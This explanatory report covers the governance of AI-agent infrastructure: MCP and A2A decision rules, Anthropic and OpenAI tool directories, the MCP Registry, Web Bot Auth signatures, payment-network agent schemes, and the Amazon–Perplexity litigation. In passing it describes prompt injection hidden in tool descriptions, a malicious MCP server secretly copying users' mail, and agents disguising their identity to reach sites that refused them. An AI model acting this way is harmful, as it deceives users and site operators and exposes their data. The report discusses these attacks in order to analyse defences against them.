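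A major change to MCP needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The proposer finds a maintainer to sponsor it and help take it through drafting and review, and the core maintainers vote on it. Bug fixes and clarifications don't need a proposal.

Outsiders can work their way up to maintainer, but people advance beyond that by invitation. To submit edits to the specification, a contributor must first become a member of the project, which takes two to three months of regular work and either one senior sponsor or two sponsors from different organisations. Becoming a maintainer takes at least six more months.

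Changing these rules is harder than changing the protocol. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, which then needs the approval of two thirds of the core maintainers and the consent of LF Projects. A lead maintainer drafted this procedure on 5 December 2025, four days before the AAIF launched. The Model Context Protocol proposal gives as reasons that no procedure existed and that it was best to settle one while the leadership was stable. It was sensible to have a procedure, but this one lets the core maintainers refuse a change to the rules and not propose one. They also owe their positions to the people whose powers they might want to limit.

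The rules reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their roles when they change jobs. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, every lead and core maintainer works for one of the eight platinum companies. Some also help run the foundation. An MCP lead maintainer chairs its Technical Committee, a core maintainer is the committee's co-chair, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer, sits on both the committee and the board.

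### How A2A makes decisions

In A2A, companies hold the seats on the technical steering committee. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, as it stood in March 2026, before the move to the AAIF, sets up eight seats, one each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company can replace its representative at will. Each has one vote, and Google has no special powers.

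A meeting needs half the committee to attend, and a decision needs a majority of those present. With four companies in the room, three votes are enough. An online vote needs a majority of the whole committee, which is five.

The founders meant this arrangement to be temporary. The committee was to decide on a permanent make-up, perhaps through elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began. Counting from June 2025, that would be December 2026, though the committee may choose another date.

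Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow each have a full vote on A2A's specification, but they are only gold members of the AAIF, the foundation that now hosts A2A. All gold members share one vote on its board.

### How older bodies share power

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's basic protocols. The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group. The group's chair judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus", often by asking people to hum for or against a proposal.

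The IETF's leaders are appointed by a committee of ten people, drawn at random each year from volunteers who have, for instance, attended three of its last five meetings. Most leaders serve for two years. If 20 people who meet the same attendance test petition to remove a leader, another committee, drawn in the same way, can do so by a three-quarters vote. A company that wanted to control the appointments would have to enter a great many employees in the draw.

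Companies still influence the IETF by paying people to work on its standards full-time. Between 2010 and 2019, the most active tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of the draft documents. Critics also say the IETF's confrontational style drives away non-profit groups. The random draw makes it harder for a few firms to choose the leaders, but it does little to change who has time to write the standards.

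The closer comparison is with two other Linux Foundation funds that also sell tiered memberships. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) looks after Kubernetes and other software for running large online services, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a popular toolkit for building AI models.

| Board seats for | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One each, at most eight members | One each | One each |
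| Gold members | One in all | One per five members, at most three | One per three members |
| Silver members | None | One per ten members, at most three | One per ten members, at most three |
| Others | None | Four, for technical leaders, users and project developers | Two, for associate members and the technical council |

The AAIF has more than enough gold and silver members to fill the CNCF's quotas. Under the CNCF's formula, its board would have three gold seats, three silver seats and four seats for technical and user representatives, for a total of ten, compared with eight platinum seats. Everyone else could then outvote the large companies, which can't happen now.

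The CNCF's charter also lists neutrality as a value and rules out "pay-to-play" decisions. It gives a separate committee to members that use the software without selling it. The AAIF has neither provision, though one of its platinum members, Bloomberg, is better known for financial data than for selling agents.

Individual projects differ as well. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-person steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch is more like MCP, with a lead maintainer who makes the final decisions, but a large enough majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove that person.

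### Is control too concentrated?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the AAIF's rules, though individually minor, together give a few firms control of a protocol that many companies now depend on. Lead maintainers could favour their employer's models, block a feature that would help a competitor, or reject a security measure their employer found inconvenient. Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of having done this.

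The closest thing to a test came in April 2026, over how host applications start the many MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. The host runs a command from a settings file, and the security firm OX Security pointed out that the official developer kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can change the settings can run any program. One proposed fix was to let hosts start only verified servers. Anthropic answered that the behavior was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy and makes host application developers responsible for protecting them. The project then changed its security policy to make this clearer.

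Anthropic's answer was defensible on the merits, because the fix would have stopped every existing server of this kind from starting until its developer published the necessary details. But it was Anthropic that answered, four months after it had given MCP away.

Defenders of MCP's structure usually argue that a young protocol needs coherent direction. A committee that gives every company its favourite feature can produce a specification that nobody can implement, as roughly happened with the official networking standards of the 1980s. Concentrated control may also improve security, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, because two people can impose an unpopular safeguard faster than a committee of rivals can agree on one.

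This is a good argument for letting two people veto changes to the specification, but a weaker one for letting them hold the role for life or giving them the sole right to propose changes to the rules. PyTorch has kept a single technical leader but lets the core maintainers remove that person. MCP could do the same without making its specification less coherent. MCP also hasn't set a date for loosening control. Only the AAIF's veto is due to expire, and it doesn't apply to how MCP chooses its leaders.

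Defenders also point out that the licence lets anyone unhappy with MCP fork it, which means copying the code and specification and developing them separately. But a protocol is useful because others use it, and the companies best able to support a rival already support MCP through the AAIF. IBM had a rival to A2A but gave it up. Bucknall and colleagues add that only developers can fork a protocol, though its failures would affect many other people.

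The threat of a fork is probably more useful to the largest companies than to small developers. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all left, most of MCP's users would go with them, so the lead maintainers have good reason to keep those three content. A small developer of MCP servers would have little effect by leaving.

Rivals have cooperated so far. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show charts and forms inside a conversation, and ChatGPT, Claude and others adopted it. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral structure for this cooperation, but the extension came out only seven weeks after the AAIF launched, so the two companies probably began work on it earlier. Still, it shows that Anthropic was willing to build on a competitor's design.

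### What happens to a product that breaks the specification

The MCP specification requires that users consent to what an agent does with their data. If a company sold an assistant that connected to MCP servers without ever asking for their consent, the AAIF and the MCP project could respond in several ways, but none would stop the assistant from working.

MCP's governors could object to a company's use of the name. LF Projects sets the trademark policy for MCP, and the Agentic AI Foundation reserves the right to end anyone's use of the foundation's name and logo. Losing the name would embarrass a company that advertises its support for MCP, but the company could drop the label and keep the product, because the open licence gives it the right to use the code and the specification.

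Conformance tests, which check whether a product follows a specification, are another possibility. According to the A2A Project's *A2A protocol roadmap*, A2A has two sets of tools for this, the A2A Inspector and the Technology Compatibility Kit. Nalley mentions similar work for MCP. The tests are voluntary, but an older version of the CNCF charter lets the CNCF's board add some pressure by running a "brand compliance program". If the AAIF did the same, a product might have to pass the tests before it could use the MCP name.

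Even then, the tests would mostly find formatting errors in messages. The Postmark server that secretly copied users' mail to an outsider could have sent correctly formatted messages while doing so.

The official developer kits are the project's strongest tool. Most developers don't write their own code for MCP's messages, so a change to the kits spreads to everyone who updates. The flaw that OX Security reported spread the same way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the kits could warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server, much as a browser warns about a bad certificate. But nobody has yet defined a certified server, and a developer could remove the warning or stay on an old version.

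Under the Model Context Protocol rules, moderators can mute or ban someone who breaks the code of conduct, and people who misbehave or stop contributing can lose their roles. The rules list no penalty for a company whose product ignores the specification. If the AAIF expelled such a company, the company would lose any votes it had but could still use the protocol.

The project can't easily retire its own mistakes either. In March 2025 MCP adopted a method that let a host register itself with a server it had never dealt with before. Zhou and colleagues, whose tests Bucknall and colleagues cite, found that 96.6 per cent of the servers they examined had flaws in their implementation. Some flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access to an account. In November 2025 the specification moved to a safer method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would keep working.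 Chrome faced a similar problem with certificates that lasted too long, and solved it by refusing any issued after a certain date.

The Forum can't enforce its rules by itself either, but the root programs enforce them by threatening to withdraw trust. Some AAIF members could do the same for MCP, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all make host applications and sit on its board. The project's rules don't require host applications to connect only to servers that pass a common test, but if the four companies agreed to do so, developers would have to take that test seriously.

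Certificate authorities also have more say over their rules than most tool makers do over theirs. The authorities can block a ballot in the Forum, although browser makers can bypass them later. Most people who build MCP servers have no vote on the AAIF's board or in the MCP project. For now they have little to fear from the specification, but they depend on the companies whose assistants their users run, any of which can refuse to connect to a server for its own reasons.

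## How AI companies decide which tools their agents can reach

A host application such as Claude or ChatGPT stands between its user and the tools an agent calls, much as a browser stands between its user and the web. The companies behind these applications are the closest counterparts to browser makers. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory of tools, and each decides alone what goes into it. Anthropic uses the name "connectors" for the MCP servers in its directory. OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which can combine an MCP server with written instructions for the model.

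A directory is weaker than a root store in two ways. A root store lists a few dozen authorities that vouch for millions of websites, but a directory lists every tool separately, so its host has much more to check. Browsers also warn users away from sites whose authority they don't trust, but users can often connect a tool that no directory lists.

### Getting into Anthropic's directory

Anthropic lets anyone with a paid Claude plan submit a server, but only an owner can submit from a company account. The developer pastes the server's web address into a portal, which connects to the server and imports its list of tools. The portal flags any tool that lacks a title or a label showing whether it only reads data or can also change it. The developer then describes the server, links to a privacy policy, declares whether the server handles health data and confirms having run every tool. The developer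 must also make seven policy acknowledgments, on matters such as financial transactions and the collection of conversation data.

The labels help determine when Claude asks permission. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time but always asks before running a destructive one, so a mislabeled tool could delete files without a prompt. Anthropic also rejects any tool that mixes safe and unsafe operations, so a calendar server, for example, needs separate tools for looking up meetings and cancelling them.

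Claude reads each tool's description to decide when to use it, so a dishonest developer can hide instructions to the model there, a form of prompt injection. Anthropic rejects descriptions that send Claude to software the user didn't ask for, interfere with its use of other tools, or contain hidden instructions. It also excludes some kinds of tools from the directory, including those that transfer money, carry advertising, or exist to generate images, video or audio with AI.

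After submission, software scans the server for compliance with the policy. By default, the server then appears in the directory as a "Community" connector, without an in-depth review by a person. Anthropic doesn't test whether the developer controls the server's domain, a check that certificate authorities make even for their cheapest certificates. However, that check wouldn't keep out a scammer with their own domain.

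### What "Verified" means

Some connectors later get a closer review and a checkmark. An automated process picks out listings that seem highly useful to Claude's users, and reviewers then run each tool to see whether it works. This focuses review on popular tools, where a fault would affect the most people, but a dangerous tool with few users may never get more than the automatic scan.

Anthropic labels some connectors "Verified", but it warns that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools after the review. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", and its *Connectors directory* also once mentioned security. Anthropic may have narrowed the review, or it may only have started describing it more carefully.

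Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as a Verified connector's. The main practical difference is that only Verified connectors can open embedded websites inside a conversation.

### Getting into OpenAI's directory

OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It requires more of developers than Anthropic does before listing anything. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers must first verify a personal or business identity. They must then prove they control the server's domain by publishing a code from OpenAI at a set address, the same kind of test Let's Encrypt uses.

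OpenAI scans the server's tools and passes the submission to a review team. The developer gives the team a test account with sample data, a video of the plugin at work, and eight test requests, five that the plugin should handle and three that it shouldn't carry out. Once the team approves the plugin, the developer can publish it. Users can then find it by searching for its name, but it appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it.

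Many of the rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* have little to do with security. Plugins may sell physical goods but not subscriptions or digital products, and banned categories include weapons, gambling and prescription drugs. A licensed pharmacy can get a certificate for its website but can't sell insulin through a ChatGPT plugin. Browser makers mostly judge how carefully certificate authorities issue certificates, rather than what websites contain. OpenAI and Anthropic also judge what a tool is for, as app store owners do.

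### When a listed tool changes

An MCP server is a live service, so its developer can change it after the review. In *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the security firm PromptArmor reports that 931 of the 2,517 connectors it tracked on Claude and ChatGPT, or 37 per cent, changed between mid-May and the end of June. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32. Across both hosts, 21 connectors that could only read data gained tools that could create, edit or delete it.

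PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, so it has an interest in making them look alarming. Most were probably ordinary product development, but a company that approved a read-only connector in May could have been using a rather different one by the end of June.

Anthropic lets developers make most of these changes on their own servers without a new submission. Only changes to the public listing, such as the tool names shown there, go to a reviewer. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* used to state that there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic has since removed that sentence, and its directory policy mentions ongoing reviews but does not specify how often they happen. Anthropic is stricter with its own plugins, which consist of files. It scans each new version and keeps offering the old one until the new one passes.

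OpenAI stores a copy of each tool's definition (its name, description, inputs and labels) and compares it daily with what the server now offers. If a calendar plugin adds a tool that deletes events, for example, ChatGPT won't offer the new tool until it passes automated checks. If the developer rewrites the description of an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old description until the new one passes.

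This protects users against changes in how a tool is described, but much less against changes in what it does. OpenAI keeps the tool's definition but no copy of the server's code, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. A developer can therefore change the code without changing the definition, and the change takes effect at once. The Postmark server that began copying users' mail could have kept the same definition.

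### Removing a tool

Anthropic may remove any listing at any time, for any reason, without liability to the developer. OpenAI reserves the same right and need not give notice, but it does tell the developer by email which checks a removed server failed, and the developer can appeal by replying. Google has similar discretion over certificate authorities.

Besides deleting a listing, OpenAI can use a "kill switch", described in its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), to disable a suspect app immediately. It can then block future calls to the app and notify the administrators of affected companies. This is faster than a root store update, but everyone who relies on the app loses it at once, because there is no equivalent of the cut-off date that root stores use to spare existing customers.

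Anthropic's terms cover removing a tool from its directories but not what happens to people who have already connected it. When a listed server moves to a new address, existing connections keep working and Claude relabels them as custom connectors. Connections to a removed tool might keep working in the same way.

Neither company appears to publish which tools it has removed and why, as Google and Mozilla did when they stopped trusting Entrust. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies remove many tools or few, or whether they treat large partners as strictly as small developers. The best-documented loss of connectors seems to have been an accident. IsDown's *Unavailable connectors in Claude.ai desktop applications* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 some connectors disappeared from organisations' lists of approved tools, and users of Claude's desktop program lost them for about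 three hours.

### Ways round the directories

Users can add a server to Claude by entering its address, whether or not Anthropic has reviewed the server. The server's developer can also provide a link that opens Claude's connection form with the name and address filled in, so the user only has to check the details and confirm. This is much easier than installing a new root certificate, which few visitors to a website would do.

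Anthropic lets a company list a connector with cautious settings in its directory and give enterprise customers a separate address for a version with wider permissions. The directory's ban on moving money doesn't apply to servers that users add themselves, but Anthropic's general rules on the use of Claude still do.

In ChatGPT's business and enterprise accounts, only an owner or administrator can add an unlisted server, through a setting called developer mode. OpenAI doesn't vet these servers, but it blocks known malicious domains, monitors calls to the tools and asks users to confirm any action that changes data. These measures give OpenAI some power over unlisted servers, but only inside its own products.

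Developers can avoid both directories by calling a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The developer's own software acts as the host. Anthropic's API has a feature that connects models to MCP servers the developer chooses. The model's maker doesn't approve each tool, but it can close the account of a developer who misuses the model.

Companies have even less control over open-source hosts. Anyone can change goose, the agent program that Block gave to the AAIF, to connect to any server. If they run it with a downloadable model on their own computer, no company can refuse them access to the model either. MCP servers can also run on a user's own machine, and Anthropic can't see the traffic of those servers or of other companies' hosts.

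### Company allowlists

Many employers want stricter control than a public directory gives them, and hosts let them keep an allowlist of the only servers their staff may use. An allowlist works like a private root store. An administrator can leave out a tool that Anthropic or OpenAI has approved and include an internal one that neither has seen.

Administrators of ChatGPT workspaces can also control what an approved tool does. They can let it read data but not write it, hold back new actions until someone has reviewed them, or restrict an email tool to addresses at approved domains. But if an administrator enables both reading and writing, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables new actions automatically.

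According to OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT's controls on custom servers don't directly govern Codex, the company's coding agent, when programmers use it from the command line. An administrator who blocks a server in ChatGPT has to block it in Codex separately.

Microsoft also leaves much to the customer's administrators. According to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot could only read data from outside services until this month, but can now create, change and delete it. Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a particular tool. Administrators can switch off the connector to prevent this.

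The products differ in what they show users about a blocked server. Bughiu (2026) compares four in *Fix*, a guide for programmers. GitHub Copilot's command-line program lists the blocked servers when it starts, and the code editor VS Code shows them as disabled. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drops a previously working server without a message. Cursor, another coding tool, doesn't run the server and has no documented message.

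A mistake in the list of allowed servers is hard to find because the program blocks servers without a warning. In Claude Code, an administrator can identify a local server by its name or by the command that starts it, but adding one command entry makes the program ignore every name entry for local servers. An administrator who means to allow one more tool may therefore block several others, and a programmer may then spend an hour checking a valid settings file. A browser shows a warning when it rejects a site's certificate, so the user knows whom to complain to.

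### The official registry

The MCP Registry, the protocol project's official open catalogue, takes almost the opposite approach to the directories. It is still in preview, and it stores descriptions of servers and directions to them. The programs stay on other services, such as the package library npm, or on their developers' own machines.

The MCP Registry requires publishers to prove that they control the domain or GitHub account in their server's name, for example by adding a record to the domain's DNS settings. This prevents a stranger from publishing under another company's domain. As with a basic web certificate, the check confirms control of a name but doesn't test how the server behaves.

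The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the services that host the code and to the catalogues that copy its entries. Its maintainers remove only "illegal content, malware, spam, and completely broken servers", leaving servers with known security flaws in place, and users are told to expect "minimal-to-no moderation". Catalogues built for users, such as GitHub's, are supposed to be more selective, but their screening can also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that security researchers got a harmless test program into nine of the 11 MCP catalogues they tried.

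Anthropic runs its directory independently of the official registry. People can find a server inside Claude only if that directory lists it, so an entry in the registry alone isn't enough.

### How fast a takedown spreads

The registry's designers expected other catalogues to copy its data about once an hour, so a malicious server may stay listed elsewhere after the registry removes it. If the maintainers delete an entry at noon, a catalogue that copies the registry every hour may keep the entry until one o'clock, and a host that copies that catalogue every hour may keep it until two. The delay is longer if either copies less often.

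An engineer who worked on two Microsoft software catalogues argued in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the registry's GitHub page, that people value a public registry largely because they can trust it. The engineer worried that if copies elsewhere were slow to update, they could undo a fast deletion. A maintainer replied that the services hosting the code should delete malicious programs, but conceded that the registry probably needed its own way to handle them and that the project had no long-term staff to do this.

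Another participant suggested keeping malicious entries visible but marking them, so that other catalogues could detect the change. The current policy is similar. The maintainers mark an entry as deleted, normally leave its details readable, and rely on the catalogues that copy it to act, though the policy doesn't require them to. Even a prompt takedown doesn't remove the program from computers where it is already installed.

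### Do host makers have the power of browser makers?

Six conditions gave browser makers their power over certificate authorities. The table shows how well each condition holds for host makers, first with the tools in their directories and then with MCP servers in general.

| Condition | Tools in a directory | MCP servers in general |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses outsiders by default | Partly | Rarely, except under a company allowlist |
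| A few gatekeepers reach nearly everybody | Strong for consumer tools | Weak |
| Access is worth a lot | Varies, and growing | Low for in-house tools |
| Users can easily switch supplier | Only where tools are interchangeable | Same |
| The gatekeeper can detect breaches | Good for definitions, poor for conduct | Poor |
| The gatekeeper gains little from excluding anyone | Doubtful | Doubtful |

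The biggest difference from browsers is what happens by default. A server outside Claude's directory doesn't appear in the directory's search and can't be suggested in a conversation, but anyone with the address can still connect it. A company allowlist restores the stronger default, because staff can't simply click past it. In those workplaces a tool maker needs the employer's approval, whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI approves of the tool.

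*Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (Сизов, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's own count. Many of them have probably never connected a tool, so removing a tool from ChatGPT would affect fewer people than that. Programmers can choose from several other hosts, and businesses can build their own.

Losing one host also hurts a tool maker less than losing one browser hurts a certificate authority. A tool that OpenAI removes can still serve Claude's users. Several host makers would have to act together to cut off a tool as thoroughly as Chrome alone cut off Chunghwa Telecom.

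A listing matters more to some tool makers than to others. Manufact, which sells software for managing MCP servers, says its signups rose more than tenfold in the days after Claude listed it (Zullo, in *Manufact is now a Claude connector*). It gives no absolute numbers, and people who use Claude connectors are an unusually good audience for that product. Large services depend less on a listing. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* reported that ChatGPT offered more than 300 integrations but kept them hard to find, and that partner companies had limited what theirs could do. A company that is reluctant to offer its full service won't worry much about being removed.

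That may be changing. In September OpenAI set out to turn ChatGPT into an app store, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026), and announced that ChatGPT would suggest apps during conversations. If users come to rely on those suggestions, a listing will become more valuable and the threat of losing it stronger.

If a host removes one weather service, users can easily switch to another that does the same job. But only Slack can provide access to a company's Slack messages, and the hosts' own rules make such tools harder to replace. OpenAI refuses plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service, and Anthropic wants servers to use systems that the developer owns or may legitimately pass requests to. These rules are sensible precautions against impostors, but they also mean that a host may leave its users with no approved substitute if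 it removes Slack's connector, so it will hesitate to remove it.

Host makers are in some ways better placed than browser makers to catch breaches. Anthropic counts the calls its products make to each listed server, along with their errors, and OpenAI compares tool definitions every day. A host has access to the request sent to a tool and the answer that comes back, but not to what the server does with the data afterwards, which is where a dishonest tool would do its harm. Outsiders see even less, because neither company has a public equivalent of the incident reports on Bugzilla.

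The last condition is the most doubtful. Anthropic has promised in its guidance that listing will always be free, so it has no fees to gain from letting a bad tool stay. The same guidance rules out favouring one connector over another. But host makers compete with some of the tools they list, which gives them a commercial reason to exclude those tools. Exclusion also hurts them less than it hurts a browser maker, because browser users run into blocked sites, while most users of an assistant never learn that a small tool left out of its directory existed.

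## How websites and payment networks decide which agents to admit

Certificates let a browser check a website, but when an agent visits a website for its user, the site also has reason to check the agent. A shop may welcome an assistant that is about to buy something but want to refuse a program that copies its whole catalogue. Host applications' directories don't cover these visits, because an agent can read and click through ordinary web pages as a person would.

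A website can decide for itself which agents to let in. It can also rely on its content delivery network, the company that delivers its pages and filters its traffic, or on the card network that carries the payment.

### How an agent signs its requests

Websites have long had two main ways to recognise automated visitors, and both are weak. A program can give its name in the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, but any program can send any name. An operator can also publish the internet addresses its programs use, but many operators rent addresses from cloud companies, and little links a rented address to the firm using it.

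In October 2025 the IETF approved a working group called Web Bot Auth to develop something better. Its leading proposal is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works for Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, and Major works for Google.

The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. Whenever the agent requests a page, it sends the public key's address and a signature made with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site and carries its own creation and expiry times, which should be no more than 24 hours apart. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

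When an agent sends a signed request to an airline, the signature covers the airline's name, so someone who copies the request can't use it at a hotel's site. But if the signature covers nothing else, the thief can attach it to any other request to the airline until the signature expires. The agent can prevent most of this by also signing the exact page and the type of request, which the draft recommends but doesn't require. To protect the contents of an order form, the agent must also sign a hash of them.

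### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows only that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major leave each site to determine who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless and whether the user authorised the request. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so an operator with a bad name can abandon its address and start again at another.

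This is close to what a basic web certificate proves, and the scheme also depends on web certificates. The site fetches the agent's key over an encrypted connection and relies on a certificate authority to confirm that it has reached the right address. But no authority vouches for the agent. The address becomes useful as the site builds a record of its holder's behavior. An operator can replace its keys without losing that record, because the record is tied to the address.

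The IETF's work on Web Bot Auth is behind schedule. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the working group aimed to send a standard to the IETF's steering group by the end of April 2026, but the August version was still a draft. The group had not adopted the June version as its own, according to TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth Signs the Sender*.

Some companies have started signing agents' requests anyway. Amazon's cloud division signs requests from AgentCore Browser, a service on which its customers run agents. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Amazon began with one key for the whole service and plans to give each customer a separate one. Until it does, a site that blocks the key because of one customer's agent will block every other customer's agents too.

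### Who keeps the list

Few sites have time to judge every agent that signs its requests, so most will want a list that somebody else keeps. Cloudflare's proposed registry format is a list of the addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can keep such a list, and a site could choose one that covers, for example, academic research agents.

Cloudflare's own list is probably the most important at present, because the company carries more than 16 per cent of the world's internet traffic (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026, *Towards an Agent-First Web*). Cloudflare introduced its list of signed agents in *The age of agents* and kept it separate from its older list of verified bots until 1 July 2026, when it merged the two.

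Operators now apply to Cloudflare through a form. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself reliably, by a signature or an older method such as a published list of IP addresses. The agent must also behave well, which includes keeping to reasonable request rates and obeying robots.txt, the file that sets out what automated visitors may fetch from a site. Applicants can read the reason for a rejection in their Cloudflare account, and the public directory shows only the agents that were accepted.

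Cloudflare removes operators that break the rules, for instance by leaving security flaws unpatched or sending traffic that doesn't match its stated purpose. It may remove everything run by an organisation that breaks them repeatedly. The best-known removal came in August 2025, when Cloudflare dropped Perplexity, an AI search company, after accusing it of using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had refused its declared ones. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare's documentation now gives Perplexity's user-driven agent as an example of an AI assistant, but under its old categories, so Cloudflare may not have readmitted the company.

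Cloudflare also labels each entry by who can operate it. A "direct" agent has one operator. An "intermediary" is a service through which many people run agents, so a site may trust the service without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing information about the end user to sites, so they can refuse one person without refusing the whole service.

A place on the list doesn't guarantee entry. Cloudflare used to exempt verified bots from its default blocking, but site owners can now set their own rules for AI crawlers and agents.

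### What the payment networks add

The card networks are building their own lists of approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the user's card number, each tied to a particular agent. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare using the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. The protocol lets a merchant check that Visa has approved an agent and whether the agent is there to browse or pay.

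Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses a different problem, how to prove what the user agreed to. The user signs an instruction, called a mandate, such as an order for a particular pair of shoes at a particular price. If the user disputes the purchase, the shop and the bank can compare it with the mandate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google Cloud and PayPal are using AP2 with A2A so that a shopping agent and a merchant's agent can agree on the goods over A2A and authorise the payment through AP2.

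An agent can still pay without any of these schemes by filling in the ordinary checkout form with the user's card details, and the shop may not notice that the buyer is an agent.

### How card networks punish merchants

Card networks have enforced private rules by contract for decades. A network has contracts with banks, which have contracts with shops. If too many customers dispute their payments to a shop, or if the shop breaks the rules on protecting card data, the network can fine the shop's bank, which normally passes the fine on to the shop. If the trouble continues, the bank can close the shop's account. Mastercard keeps a file of shops that banks have dropped, which other banks check before they accept a new shop.

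Card networks' penalties differ from browser distrust mainly because they vary in size. Browser makers' only heavy penalty is to remove a certificate authority from their root stores, which they were slow to do to Entrust. A fine would have been easier to impose. A shop has also agreed by contract to the card rules, whereas a website owner whose certificate authority is removed has no agreement with the browser maker.

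Card networks also get better evidence of harm than the web certificate system does, because customers who don't receive their goods complain to their banks, and the networks can count the complaints. If networks can tell which agent placed each order, they could also count disputes by agent, which would give them evidence about conduct that a signature doesn't provide.

Payment networks have more to gain from lax rules than browser makers do. They earn fees on payments, so a busy agent that causes a moderate number of disputes may still be profitable for them. Browser makers mostly have no such income.

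### Amazon and Perplexity

A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity has become the main test of whether a site can block an agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity then declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

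In an October 2025 letter, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising its Comet assistant as Google's Chrome browser. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that the letter left room for an agent that identified itself and followed Amazon's conditions. Perplexity replied that the assistant works for the user and that companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they choose (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

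Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts until the case was decided. In her view, the user's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused permission (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

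On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law.

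The same court had sided with a website in 2016, when it let Facebook revoke the access of Power Ventures, a company to which users had willingly given their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The judges treated that case as different because Power's own systems had sent messages on Facebook.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not pick the best product or price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Mozilla had joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

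This is a narrow victory for agents. The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws, and they left open whether Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms of service. Courts might treat an agent differently if it acts more independently or contacts the site from its maker's servers. That could matter for services like AgentCore Browser, where the browser runs in a data centre. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve any agent it detects.

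### Amazon blocks Muse

On the evening of 20 September, ten days after losing in court again, Amazon used that freedom to begin blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. It showed users a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon had asked Meta to take the store out of Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see users' passwords.

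Amazon says Muse did not identify itself, but Amazon recognised it. A company of Amazon's size evidently has other ways to detect an agent, but a small shop may not.

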